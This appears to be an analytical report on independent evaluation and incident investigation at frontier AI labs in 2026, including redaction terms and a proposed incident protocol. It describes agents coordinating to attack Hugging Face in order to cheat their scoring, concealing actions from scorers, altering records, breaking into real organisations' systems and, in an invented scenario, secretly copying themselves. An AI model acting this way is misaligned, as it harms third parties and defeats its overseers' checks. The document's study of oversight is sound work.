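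For the much larger Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their internal models and read the models' chains of thought. They also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do and how the companies controlled them. METR wrote a private report for each company and a public one of more than 300 pages about all four, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that helped negotiate the agreements. The public report assesses whether an AI agent inside one of these companies would have the means, motive and opportunity to deliberately cause harm.

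Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* describes how the companies could decide which of their non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the rest. Covering four companies together, rather than one at a time, lets METR describe a problem across the industry without exposing the company where it found it, but readers may not learn which company has the problem.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

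In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. The proposal followed a series of incidents in which AI agents had acted outside their instructions. Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators whether or not other companies did.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies agreed on an accord at the White House. The companies accepted independent audits and protections against AI systems getting into places they shouldn't, and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that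 the accord also covers internal monitoring but creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". Legally, that is fair, since the accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promise. But making the promise publicly makes it harder for a company to refuse all outside evaluation.

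Anthropic announced the first of its embedded teams, from the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to employees directly. The company also admits that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

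On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). The six team members have company laptops, desks in the office and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, but it can demand the removal of information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may describe the cuts and say whether it thinks they are justified, without revealing the removed information. These details come from Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report that quotes the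 company.

OpenAI gives outsiders access for particular projects. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026. In October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, tried to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. They found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. The Frontier Risk Report is the clearest public example of Google's terms for outside access. METR's 2026 updates include separate reviews or tests of Anthropic and OpenAI but none of Google or Meta.

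Government institutes are a partial alternative to evaluators picked by a company. Britain's AISI published its own account of the Mythos 5 tests in August 2026 and another report in October, on the same day as Anthropic's. The EU's AI Office pays METR for technical advice on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

### Who decides what readers see

An evaluator can see a great deal that it can't publish, because companies usually keep a redaction right, the contractual power to remove non-public information from an outsider's report. METR's work for Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows that what an evaluator can publish depends heavily on the details of that right.

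In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the risk that Anthropic's models might act against people's intentions in such settings. Anthropic had the right to block the review or cut any part of it. The reviewers reported that the company cut nothing and that its comments led only to minor changes in wording and method. They had agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced its new policy on evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

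METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came two weeks later and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In this case Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material.

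| METR's work | What METR saw | What the company could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models, chains of thought and non-public information from four companies | Non-public evidence it did not approve for release |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | Anything, including the whole review |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Eleven weeks of internal data and about 15 interviews | Any non-public information |
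| Embedded team, from October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Information in a few categories fixed in advance |

The October review had the harshest terms but no cuts, because it assessed a document that Anthropic had written. The November study had somewhat better terms but many cuts, because it drew on benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and conversations with researchers. The more an outsider sees, the more there is to remove, so the number of cuts is a poor measure of a company's openness.

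The November cuts still mattered. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) led its story with that figure, but METR was far from certain of it and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The benchmark scores therefore leave open whether the pace had barely changed or nearly tripled. METR also relied on other evidence to settle on about two, and readers can't see much of that evidence.

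Anthropic said that it had removed information that could help other developers go faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, and the cuts also make sense as a safety measure if faster AI development is dangerous. But the public needs much the same facts about Anthropic's speed to judge the risk as rivals would most like to have, so this reason could justify hiding almost anything important on the subject.

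The new terms might not have kept the evidence from being cut. METR began the assessment in August, two months before Anthropic announced narrower categories, so it was probably working under an earlier agreement. The example categories Anthropic gave in October don't include help to competitors, but they do include details of how its models are built, which the company could interpret broadly. METR's new right to say whether a cut was justified may matter more than the categories.

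Even a heavily cut report can correct what a company has said. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the document's indicators implied 1.97, and Brinsa relays METR's suggestion that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but said that they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Nobody outside the company could have made either point without access.

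In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, argues that evaluators should above all make evidence public. An accountant can certify a company's books without publishing the invoices because everyone accepts the same accounting rules. Cotra points out that nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control, and that AI companies don't make standard claims for an auditor to check. If experts disagree about the method, they need to see the data, because an evaluator's assurance settles little. This seems right, and is a strong argument against treating the November assessment as an audit.

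### Objections to the current arrangements

The simplest objection is that companies pay for their own assessment. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic accepts that money from a common pool or from governments would be better, and says it is paying because neither source exists yet. That is a reasonable excuse for starting this way but a weak one for continuing for five years, since a group of companies could set up a pool themselves.

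METR takes no money from AI companies. It relies on donations and declines any from employees of frontier AI companies. It does, however, accept free tokens, the units in which companies sell use of their models. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that these tokens are worth millions of dollars. Free tokens are hard to criticise when METR uses them to test a model, because it would otherwise have to pay the company it was assessing. But METR also uses them for general research and engineering, where they are closer to a gift.

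SE Gyges's most serious complaint is about social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties would often have to withdraw from an audit. SE Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to a grant-maker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. METR says on its page About METR that it has a conflict of interest policy, reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports.

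Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it, so METR's record is better evidence of its independence. In May 2026 METR (2026) published its view that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, and Anthropic began revising the report. METR also disagreed with Anthropic over the early warning threshold. Both cases show that METR will contradict Anthropic in public, but not what it would do if a finding could delay a valuable product.

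METR is also small, with about 35 staff according to SE Gyges, while Anthropic employs thousands. The November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half people working for eleven weeks. Money may no longer be the main limit, because METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and in October was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, the AI model-sharing platform whose break-in METR had investigated that summer. But more evaluators will help only if they know what to look for. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, stressed expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also found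 many doubts about the state of the science.

The hardest objection to answer is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Amodei and the company both compare embedded evaluators to the government inspectors who work inside large banks. SE Gyges replies that bank inspectors have legal authority and that a bank can't send them away. Anthropic's promise not to veto publication partly answers the objection, because METR could presumably tell the public if the company ended its access, which would embarrass Anthropic. The promise would be much less useful in an emergency, when the company would have the most to hide and investigators would have the least time to argue about access. Anthropic was also free to decline individual requests for information during the November assessment, although METR got more than it had expected.

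Academics get little of this access. A university team can query public models, and can inspect or fine-tune models with downloadable weights, but it can't read a frontier company's logs or test its unreleased models. The companies have some reason for caution, since every additional group could leak something. METR tells only the researchers on a project about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename (METR (2026)). Attackers still stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

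A secure analysis platform like OpenSAFELY would reduce that danger, because outsiders could study the logs without copying them. It would not help with questions that require talking to staff or testing an unreleased model, so a few embedded evaluators would still be needed.

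## July to November 2026: investigating AI incidents without a standing plan

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how OpenAI scored the exercises so that they could cheat. OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They had to agree on terms with the company after the attack.

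| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July | OpenAI begins the ExploitGym runs |
| 8 July | Agents start their main message board |
| 10 July | Agents begin trying to get into Hugging Face |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents join the attack and get into its servers |
| 12 July | Many of the runs end and the attack fades |
| 13 July | Last significant attack; Hugging Face cuts the agents off |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the break-in |
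| 29 July | OpenAI and the investigators agree terms; the first visit starts that evening |
| 26 August | The investigators and OpenAI publish separate reports |

The investigators were looking at data eight days after the disclosure, which was quick, but only one company had to give permission. The longer delay came before the disclosure. Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that one OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board in late May, and that another found related activity on 27 June. OpenAI worked out what was going on only about a week after the attack of 11 July. As with Ebola in 2014, a ready protocol would have been no use until somebody recognised the emergency.

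### Seven questions

The two sides agreed on seven questions. The first six resemble questions that METR had earlier proposed for any such investigation, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The table gives the preliminary answers from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and did OpenAI mean to release them? | About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model not meant for release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model |
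| What instructions did the agents have? | Exercises that each allowed only one kind of solution, and later requests from other agents |
| What did they do, and in what order? | A day-by-day account |
| What was their reasoning? | They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined in to help the shared effort |
| Did they try to conceal their actions? | Yes, mainly from the automatic scorer; the evidence that they hid from people was weaker |
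| Did they work together? | Yes, through more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Did the exercises contribute? | Yes; an estimated 30–40% were impossible to solve as set, which led agents to look for ways to cheat |

Everything else was out of scope, including how training had produced this behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned fixes.

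OpenAI also limited the period covered to 26 June to 13 July. It chose 26 June because an agent first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems that day, and 13 July because that was the date of the last significant attack on Hugging Face. But agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The period is better suited to studying what happened to Hugging Face than to finding out why OpenAI's agents behaved this way or when the company could have stopped them.

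### Data that came late

OpenAI and the investigators had planned one two-day visit. There were three visits, six days in all, because the first two sets of transcripts (the records of what each agent wrote and did) were incomplete.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | 1.2 million |
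| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million |

OpenAI had picked the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. Studying only those was a bit like studying a new infection only in intensive care patients. The final set came from a simpler search, for any agent in the ExploitGym runs that had used the main message board.

To estimate how much they were missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. On the second visit they found fewer than half of the transcripts, and OpenAI, repeating the check on a larger scale, estimated that about 30% of activity was covered. On the third visit, coverage was a little over 90%. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of six to nine percentage points at these levels, which is too small to explain the difference.

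The extra data changed the findings. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the team's understanding of what had happened and what the agents were trying to do "shifted greatly" during the last visit. One agent had coordinated much of the work, but until then the investigators had thought its name referred to a stage in one of the projects. They also learned only then that the agents had altered some of the records. If they had published after the two days originally planned, they would have had most of the message board but little idea of who was writing to whom.

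On 3 August they had asked for a broader set of data, but offered to proceed without it if the report could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted, saying the data would take substantial extra time to reconstruct. Nine days later it invited them back to see a more complete set.

### Which limits were avoidable

An agreement made in advance could have prevented much of this delay. It could have required the company to copy the evidence at once and to give investigators every transcript connected with an incident, chosen by a rule they could check. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. A common format for logs, the equivalent of a case report form, would also have helped. The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so the investigators had to estimate the times and check their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

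The restrictions on dates and topics were choices, so the parties could have settled them earlier, in calmer conditions. OpenAI might not have agreed to a wider scope even then, because a company that wants to keep outsiders away from its training methods in July probably wanted the same in January.

The investigators could not query the internal model behind 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and told them that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just helped to attack another company, but it prevented anyone outside OpenAI from rerunning the model with one detail changed to see whether it would still join the attack. A plan could have provided for a sealed copy that investigators could run on isolated computers.

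The investigators would have had too much evidence to read themselves under any agreement. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, three people reading full time at 250 words a minute would need about 11 years to read 1,300 of them. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about $400,000 of free credits in six days. OpenAI raised their rate limit for its models tenfold between the first visit and the third.

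These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues say that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Perrigo (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that they were concerned that relying on AI could weaken the investigation.

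A plan could have reduced this last problem, though not removed it, by having the investigators repeat important parts of the analysis with a model from another developer. OpenAI was very unlikely to send confidential transcripts to a rival, but it could have run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. Two unrelated models are less likely to share a reason to hide something, although they can still make the same mistake.

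### The critics and the investigators' reply

Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI for bringing in respected researchers, and accept that it may have had good reasons for some of the limits. They object that the company, which had a great deal to lose, chose the investigators, the questions and the evidence, and also decides what to do about the findings. They point out that the same will be true of the next incident.

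OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed some figures and some background on how it had trained and used the internal model. It allowed only 30 of the more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased the rest. The investigators say that OpenAI cut nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the text notes it. METR's November assessment of research at Anthropic lost most of its best evidence under a similar right, so the wording of the right does not determine how much a company will cut.

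Investigators also face a subtler pressure, because they want to be invited again. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good relationships with companies, and that they knew their work might discourage developers from calling in outsiders in future. They say this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating the redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Readers cannot tell which passages were affected.

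They reply to the criticism by saying that bringing in independent researchers early is very valuable and that the exercise sets "an excellent precedent". They describe OpenAI's staff as forthcoming. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth while OpenAI was still investigating and did not yet fully understand the incident.

Both sides have a point, and they disagree less than it seems, since Cotra herself wrote that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to volunteer for outside investigation. For a first attempt, this investigation was better than its terms suggest, largely because the investigators had secured the right to describe those terms. Their drafts listed the gaps in the data, and after each of the first two drafts, OpenAI asked them back to fill some of the gaps. But "precedent" is too strong a word, because nothing obliges OpenAI or any other company to do the same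 next time.

### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its past hacking tests. It began the review on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each case the instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and a Claude model got into a real organisation's systems.

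This was quick because the records already existed, as they did for the vaccine studies. It was also necessary. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published its findings on 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic found the fourth incident in August, while gathering records for METR. It dated from January 2026, and the first search had missed it because the AI agent doing the searching overlooked a group of transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged the 9.2 million, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

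That is only partly reassuring, because four known cases are a weak test. A search that missed a third of all incidents would still have a 20% chance of finding all four. The search also relied on Claude to judge Claude's behavior. When Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads chains of thought, the monitor missed the worst of the incidents because it accepted the model's reasoning that the setting was simulated.

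Anthropic also changed its diagnosis. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment one, because the models said they thought they were in a simulation. On 9 September it withdrew that view and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on its own statements.

Some of the best evidence for the change came from experiments in which the researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the transcript of the worst incident and changed what it could see. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. The investigators at OpenAI could not run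 this kind of experiment on the main model there.

Anthropic also arranged an outside inquiry, by METR, on much broader terms than OpenAI's. The agreement runs for eight weeks, but the two sides can extend it, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

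But the terms took longer to settle. Anthropic was already talking to METR on 30 July. A month later, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it was still "planning to work with METR". It announced the signed agreement on 9 September, two weeks after OpenAI's investigators had published their report. OpenAI had offered a narrow inquiry within days, while Anthropic took about six weeks to offer a broad one.

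The eight weeks from 9 September ended on 4 November. On 5 December, METR's home page featured its OpenAI investigation and its assessment of Anthropic's research, but no report on these four incidents. For now, the public has only Anthropic's account of them.

AISI ran the tests in which Mythos 5 acted against real organisations, so it did not have to negotiate for the transcripts. It had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its normal practice in hacking tests at the time. According to Anthropic, this is no longer AISI's normal practice.

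## What a plan agreed before an AI incident would contain

OpenAI agreed terms with its investigators eight days after it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic and METR took about six weeks. A company and its investigators could settle most of these terms before an incident and keep them as a dormant protocol. No company seems to have signed a complete protocol, but researchers have proposed most of the parts, and companies already use a few of them.

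METR made the most direct proposal on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log every incident in which an agent acts against people's intentions, and to have independent researchers lead, or at least review, a deeper investigation of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 such incidents in its Frontier Risk Report in May.

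Two earlier papers cover other parts of such a plan. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the evidence an investigator needs to find the cause of an agent's failure. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments should share their emergency plans with one another in advance.

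The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, distinguishes between sharing warnings with other companies, reporting incidents to a government, and responding to limit the damage. Companies can do all three without anyone finding out why the incident happened, which requires an investigation.

### When the plan starts

The company, a victim and a named investigator should each have the power to activate the plan. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder.

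The plan's trigger should be something an agent did, because nobody will know the agent's reasons on the first day. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about working out why a model misbehaved, points out that a bad action alone does not show bad intentions. In most published cases that researchers examined more closely, they found a harmless explanation.

Severity levels decide how much happens next. Mengesha's model is the nuclear industry, where a standard scale lets people in different organisations understand an incident without arguing about words in the middle of it. AI has no agreed equivalent. The companies' safety policies do set thresholds, but mostly for what a model is able to do, not for what it has done. A simple scale might look like this:

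| Level | What an agent has done | What the plan requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broken a rule without leaving its own workspace | The company logs the incident and keeps the records |
| 2 | Entered company systems without permission, or tampered with records | Investigators hear within a day and establish the basic facts |
| 3 | Entered another organisation's systems, or harmed somebody | The same, followed by a full inquiry into the cause |

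METR's proposal supports this kind of tiering. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner. Letting a company choose its own tier, as ISARIC's tiered protocol let each hospital do, would be a mistake because the company has an interest in choosing the lowest.

### The records

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an incident into three kinds. They borrow the approach from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from a pilot's error to the conditions and management decisions behind it.

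| Kind of cause | Example | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training rewarded the wrong behaviour | Logs of what changed between versions, and documents about the training data |
| Context | A web page contained hidden instructions | The user's request, everything the agent read, and the state of its tools |
| Cognitive error | The agent overlooked or misread something important | Its chain of thought and its actions |

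The paper's example is EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot mistook the hidden instructions for the user's or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. The fix depends on which happened, because teaching a model to spot such instructions would not help if it already can. To find out, investigators would need the logs and the chain of thought.

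Those records may not last long enough. When the paper came out, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if they broke its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed with some business customers to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep records for a default period, extend it if an investigation needs it, and keep records longer where agents handle money or other people's accounts.

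Thirty days would be far too short a time to keep records of a company's own tests. One OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board in late May, almost eight weeks before the disclosure, and Anthropic found its January incident in August. A year seems a reasonable minimum for records of internal tests and internal agents, which raise fewer privacy problems than customers' conversations.

The plan also has to cover contractors. Anthropic reported in September that all four of its incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. If a partner holds some of the logs and has signed no agreement, investigators will have to negotiate with it separately.

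Nurses had no time to fill in ISARIC's long case report form, but software can write these logs automatically, so the main limits are storage and privacy.

### Questions and analyses

METR divides the core questions into two groups. The first is about the extent of the misbehaviour. These questions resemble the ones OpenAI's investigators answered, but also cover what safeguards were on and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. The second group is about the root cause, which OpenAI had put out of scope. These questions include whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the company's planned fix would deal with the cause.

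To answer both groups, METR says investigators need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data with a classifier, a program that flags similar behaviour. For the most thorough inquiries, it suggests ablation, which means retraining a model without part of its training data to see whether the behaviour changes. Repeating a frontier model's whole training would probably cost too much, but a company might be able to repeat only the last stage or use a smaller model.

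Investigators should also write down their main analyses before they see the data, as trial statisticians do. Otherwise they may unintentionally keep trying methods until one gives a result they or the company expected. The most useful analysis to specify in advance is probably the rerun with one thing changed, which Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.

Investigators need enough reruns to detect a change in an agent's behavior. Suppose the agent misbehaves in 50% of reruns, and clearer instructions reduce this to 35%. Investigators would need about 170 reruns with each set of instructions to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. With 20 of each, they would usually miss it.

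None of the published proposals seems to specify the analyses or the computing budget in advance. OpenAI's investigators used about $400,000 of credits in six days. At that rate, eight working weeks would cost about $2.7 million, and reruns would add to that. A company can supply the computing cheaply from its own machines, but the plan should guarantee an amount so that investigators don't have to ask permission for each experiment.

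### Access, publication and people

Anthropic's October agreement with METR's embedded team, which limits redactions to a few fixed categories, is the closest thing to standing terms. The four-company pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a weaker template because METR did not design it to provide "robust accountability".

An incident plan would also need to set a deadline for redactions, after which the investigators may publish, because a company that has just had an accident can gain a lot by delaying. It would need to name somebody outside both organisations, such as a retired judge with security clearance, to settle disputes about whether a redaction fits the agreed categories.

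The plan would also name the investigators. METR and Redwood Research have done this work, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, is preparing to become an embedded evaluator. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

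That is a good reason to have evaluators inside the company before an incident, so that they could start collecting evidence within hours. But they should not lead the full inquiry, since one question will be why they did not notice the problem. A second team should lead it, made up of people with no shares in the company, no recent jobs there and no close personal ties to the staff involved. Each key investigator also needs a deputy, as in ASAP, the hibernated steroid trial, because the specialists are few and may already be busy with another incident.

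Mengesha recommends regular tabletop exercises, in which the people responsible talk through an imaginary emergency. A more demanding rehearsal would be to pick an ordinary test from three months earlier and ask the company for every transcript. If that took three weeks, the rehearsal would show the delay before a real incident. The nearest existing practice is the exercises in which outsiders attacked Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring systems, but these tested whether a company would notice an incident, not whether anyone could investigate it.

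METR plans to spend part of its $71 million in new commitments on investigating incidents. But there is no shared fund reserved for such investigations, so a second team would have to find its own money.

### What the law requires

The reporting laws have short deadlines.

| Place | Law | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
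| New York | RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU | AI Act | Without undue delay |
| EU, companies that follow the code of practice | Code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

California's law might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the law's categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company could dispute for a long time whether its agents had done that.

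Even when the law applies, the company only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. It does not have to hand over transcripts or let anyone rerun the model. Ezell and colleagues found that a draft of the EU's code went further and called for the chain of events and a root cause analysis, but the company writes that analysis itself.

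The EU's AI Act separately allows the European Commission to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine companies that refuse. These powers, which took effect in August 2026, give outside researchers no access unless the Commission appoints them.

American officials have had to ask OpenAI for information about the attack. Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. On 30 September, METR's president told Hawley's subcommittee that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (full text in Painter (2026), *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Three state lawmakers, including sponsors of the California and New York laws, called on the companies to form a safety pact (KTVU (2026), *Lawmakers call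 on AI companies to establish safety pact*), presumably because they didn't think their own laws were enough.

### An invented incident

Suppose a company uses AI agents to write software. Some of the agents secretly open accounts with a cloud provider and run extra copies of themselves there to finish their work faster. The company, its contractors and two teams of investigators have already signed a plan.

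| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Hour 1 | The supplier calls about 40 accounts that nobody ordered. The company's duty officer declares level 3, cuts the agents' access and stops all deletion of logs |
| Day 1 | The company tells the investigators and stores a sealed copy of the model |
| Day 2 | The investigators get every transcript that mentions the supplier, and 1,000 others chosen at random |
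| Day 5 | The company sends its first report to the EU, and the investigators publish the basic facts |
| Weeks 2–3 | The investigators rerun the model and interview staff |
| Weeks 4–5 | They search the training records |
| Week 6 | The company gets the draft and has ten working days to request cuts |
| Week 8 | The investigators publish, with a description of each cut |

On day 2 the investigators pick 100 entries from the supplier's logs and look for the matching transcripts. They find 81. The other 19 come from tests that a contractor runs. The contractor has signed the plan, so it sends its records on day 4. None of the 1,000 random transcripts shows anything similar, so the behaviour probably occurs in fewer than 0.3% of the transcripts that don't mention the supplier.

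The plan specifies 200 reruns for each version of the instructions.

| Instructions | Reruns in which the agent opened secret accounts |
|---|---|
| As in the incident | 90 (45%) |
| With an explicit ban on new accounts | 84 (42%) |
| With a notice that staff will review every action | 20 (10%) |

The difference between 45% and 42% could easily be chance, so unclear instructions were probably not the main cause. The agents mostly behaved when they expected somebody to check, which suggests they knew people would object. This is much stronger evidence than the original transcripts, in which an agent might have written that it thought new accounts were allowed.

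The classifier then flags 3,100 of two million training episodes. The investigators check 200 of these by hand and find that 150 are genuine, which implies about 2,300 genuine cases among those flagged. The agent received a high score in most of them, so training had rewarded the behaviour. The company now knows what to change, but testing the change will take longer than eight weeks.

The reruns may also have legal consequences. Nobody was hurt, so California's law applies only if the agents' deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company may not have good evidence of that until week 3, and could argue that the 15 days start then.

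The plan saves time mainly at the beginning. OpenAI's investigators first saw a nearly complete set of transcripts 25 days after the disclosure, compared with four days after the supplier's call in this case. The plan does not shorten the weeks in which the agents were opening accounts and nobody noticed.

### Objections

The next incident will probably not look like this one, but ISARIC's protocol worked for very different diseases because the parts settled in advance depended little on the disease. Rules about who may read the logs and who may publish depend just as little on what an agent did. The comparison fails when no single company is behind an incident. If thousands of people run a model with downloadable weights on their own computers, nobody holds all the logs. Mengesha also gives the example of psychological harm that builds up slowly among vulnerable users, which would not set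 off any trigger in the table above.

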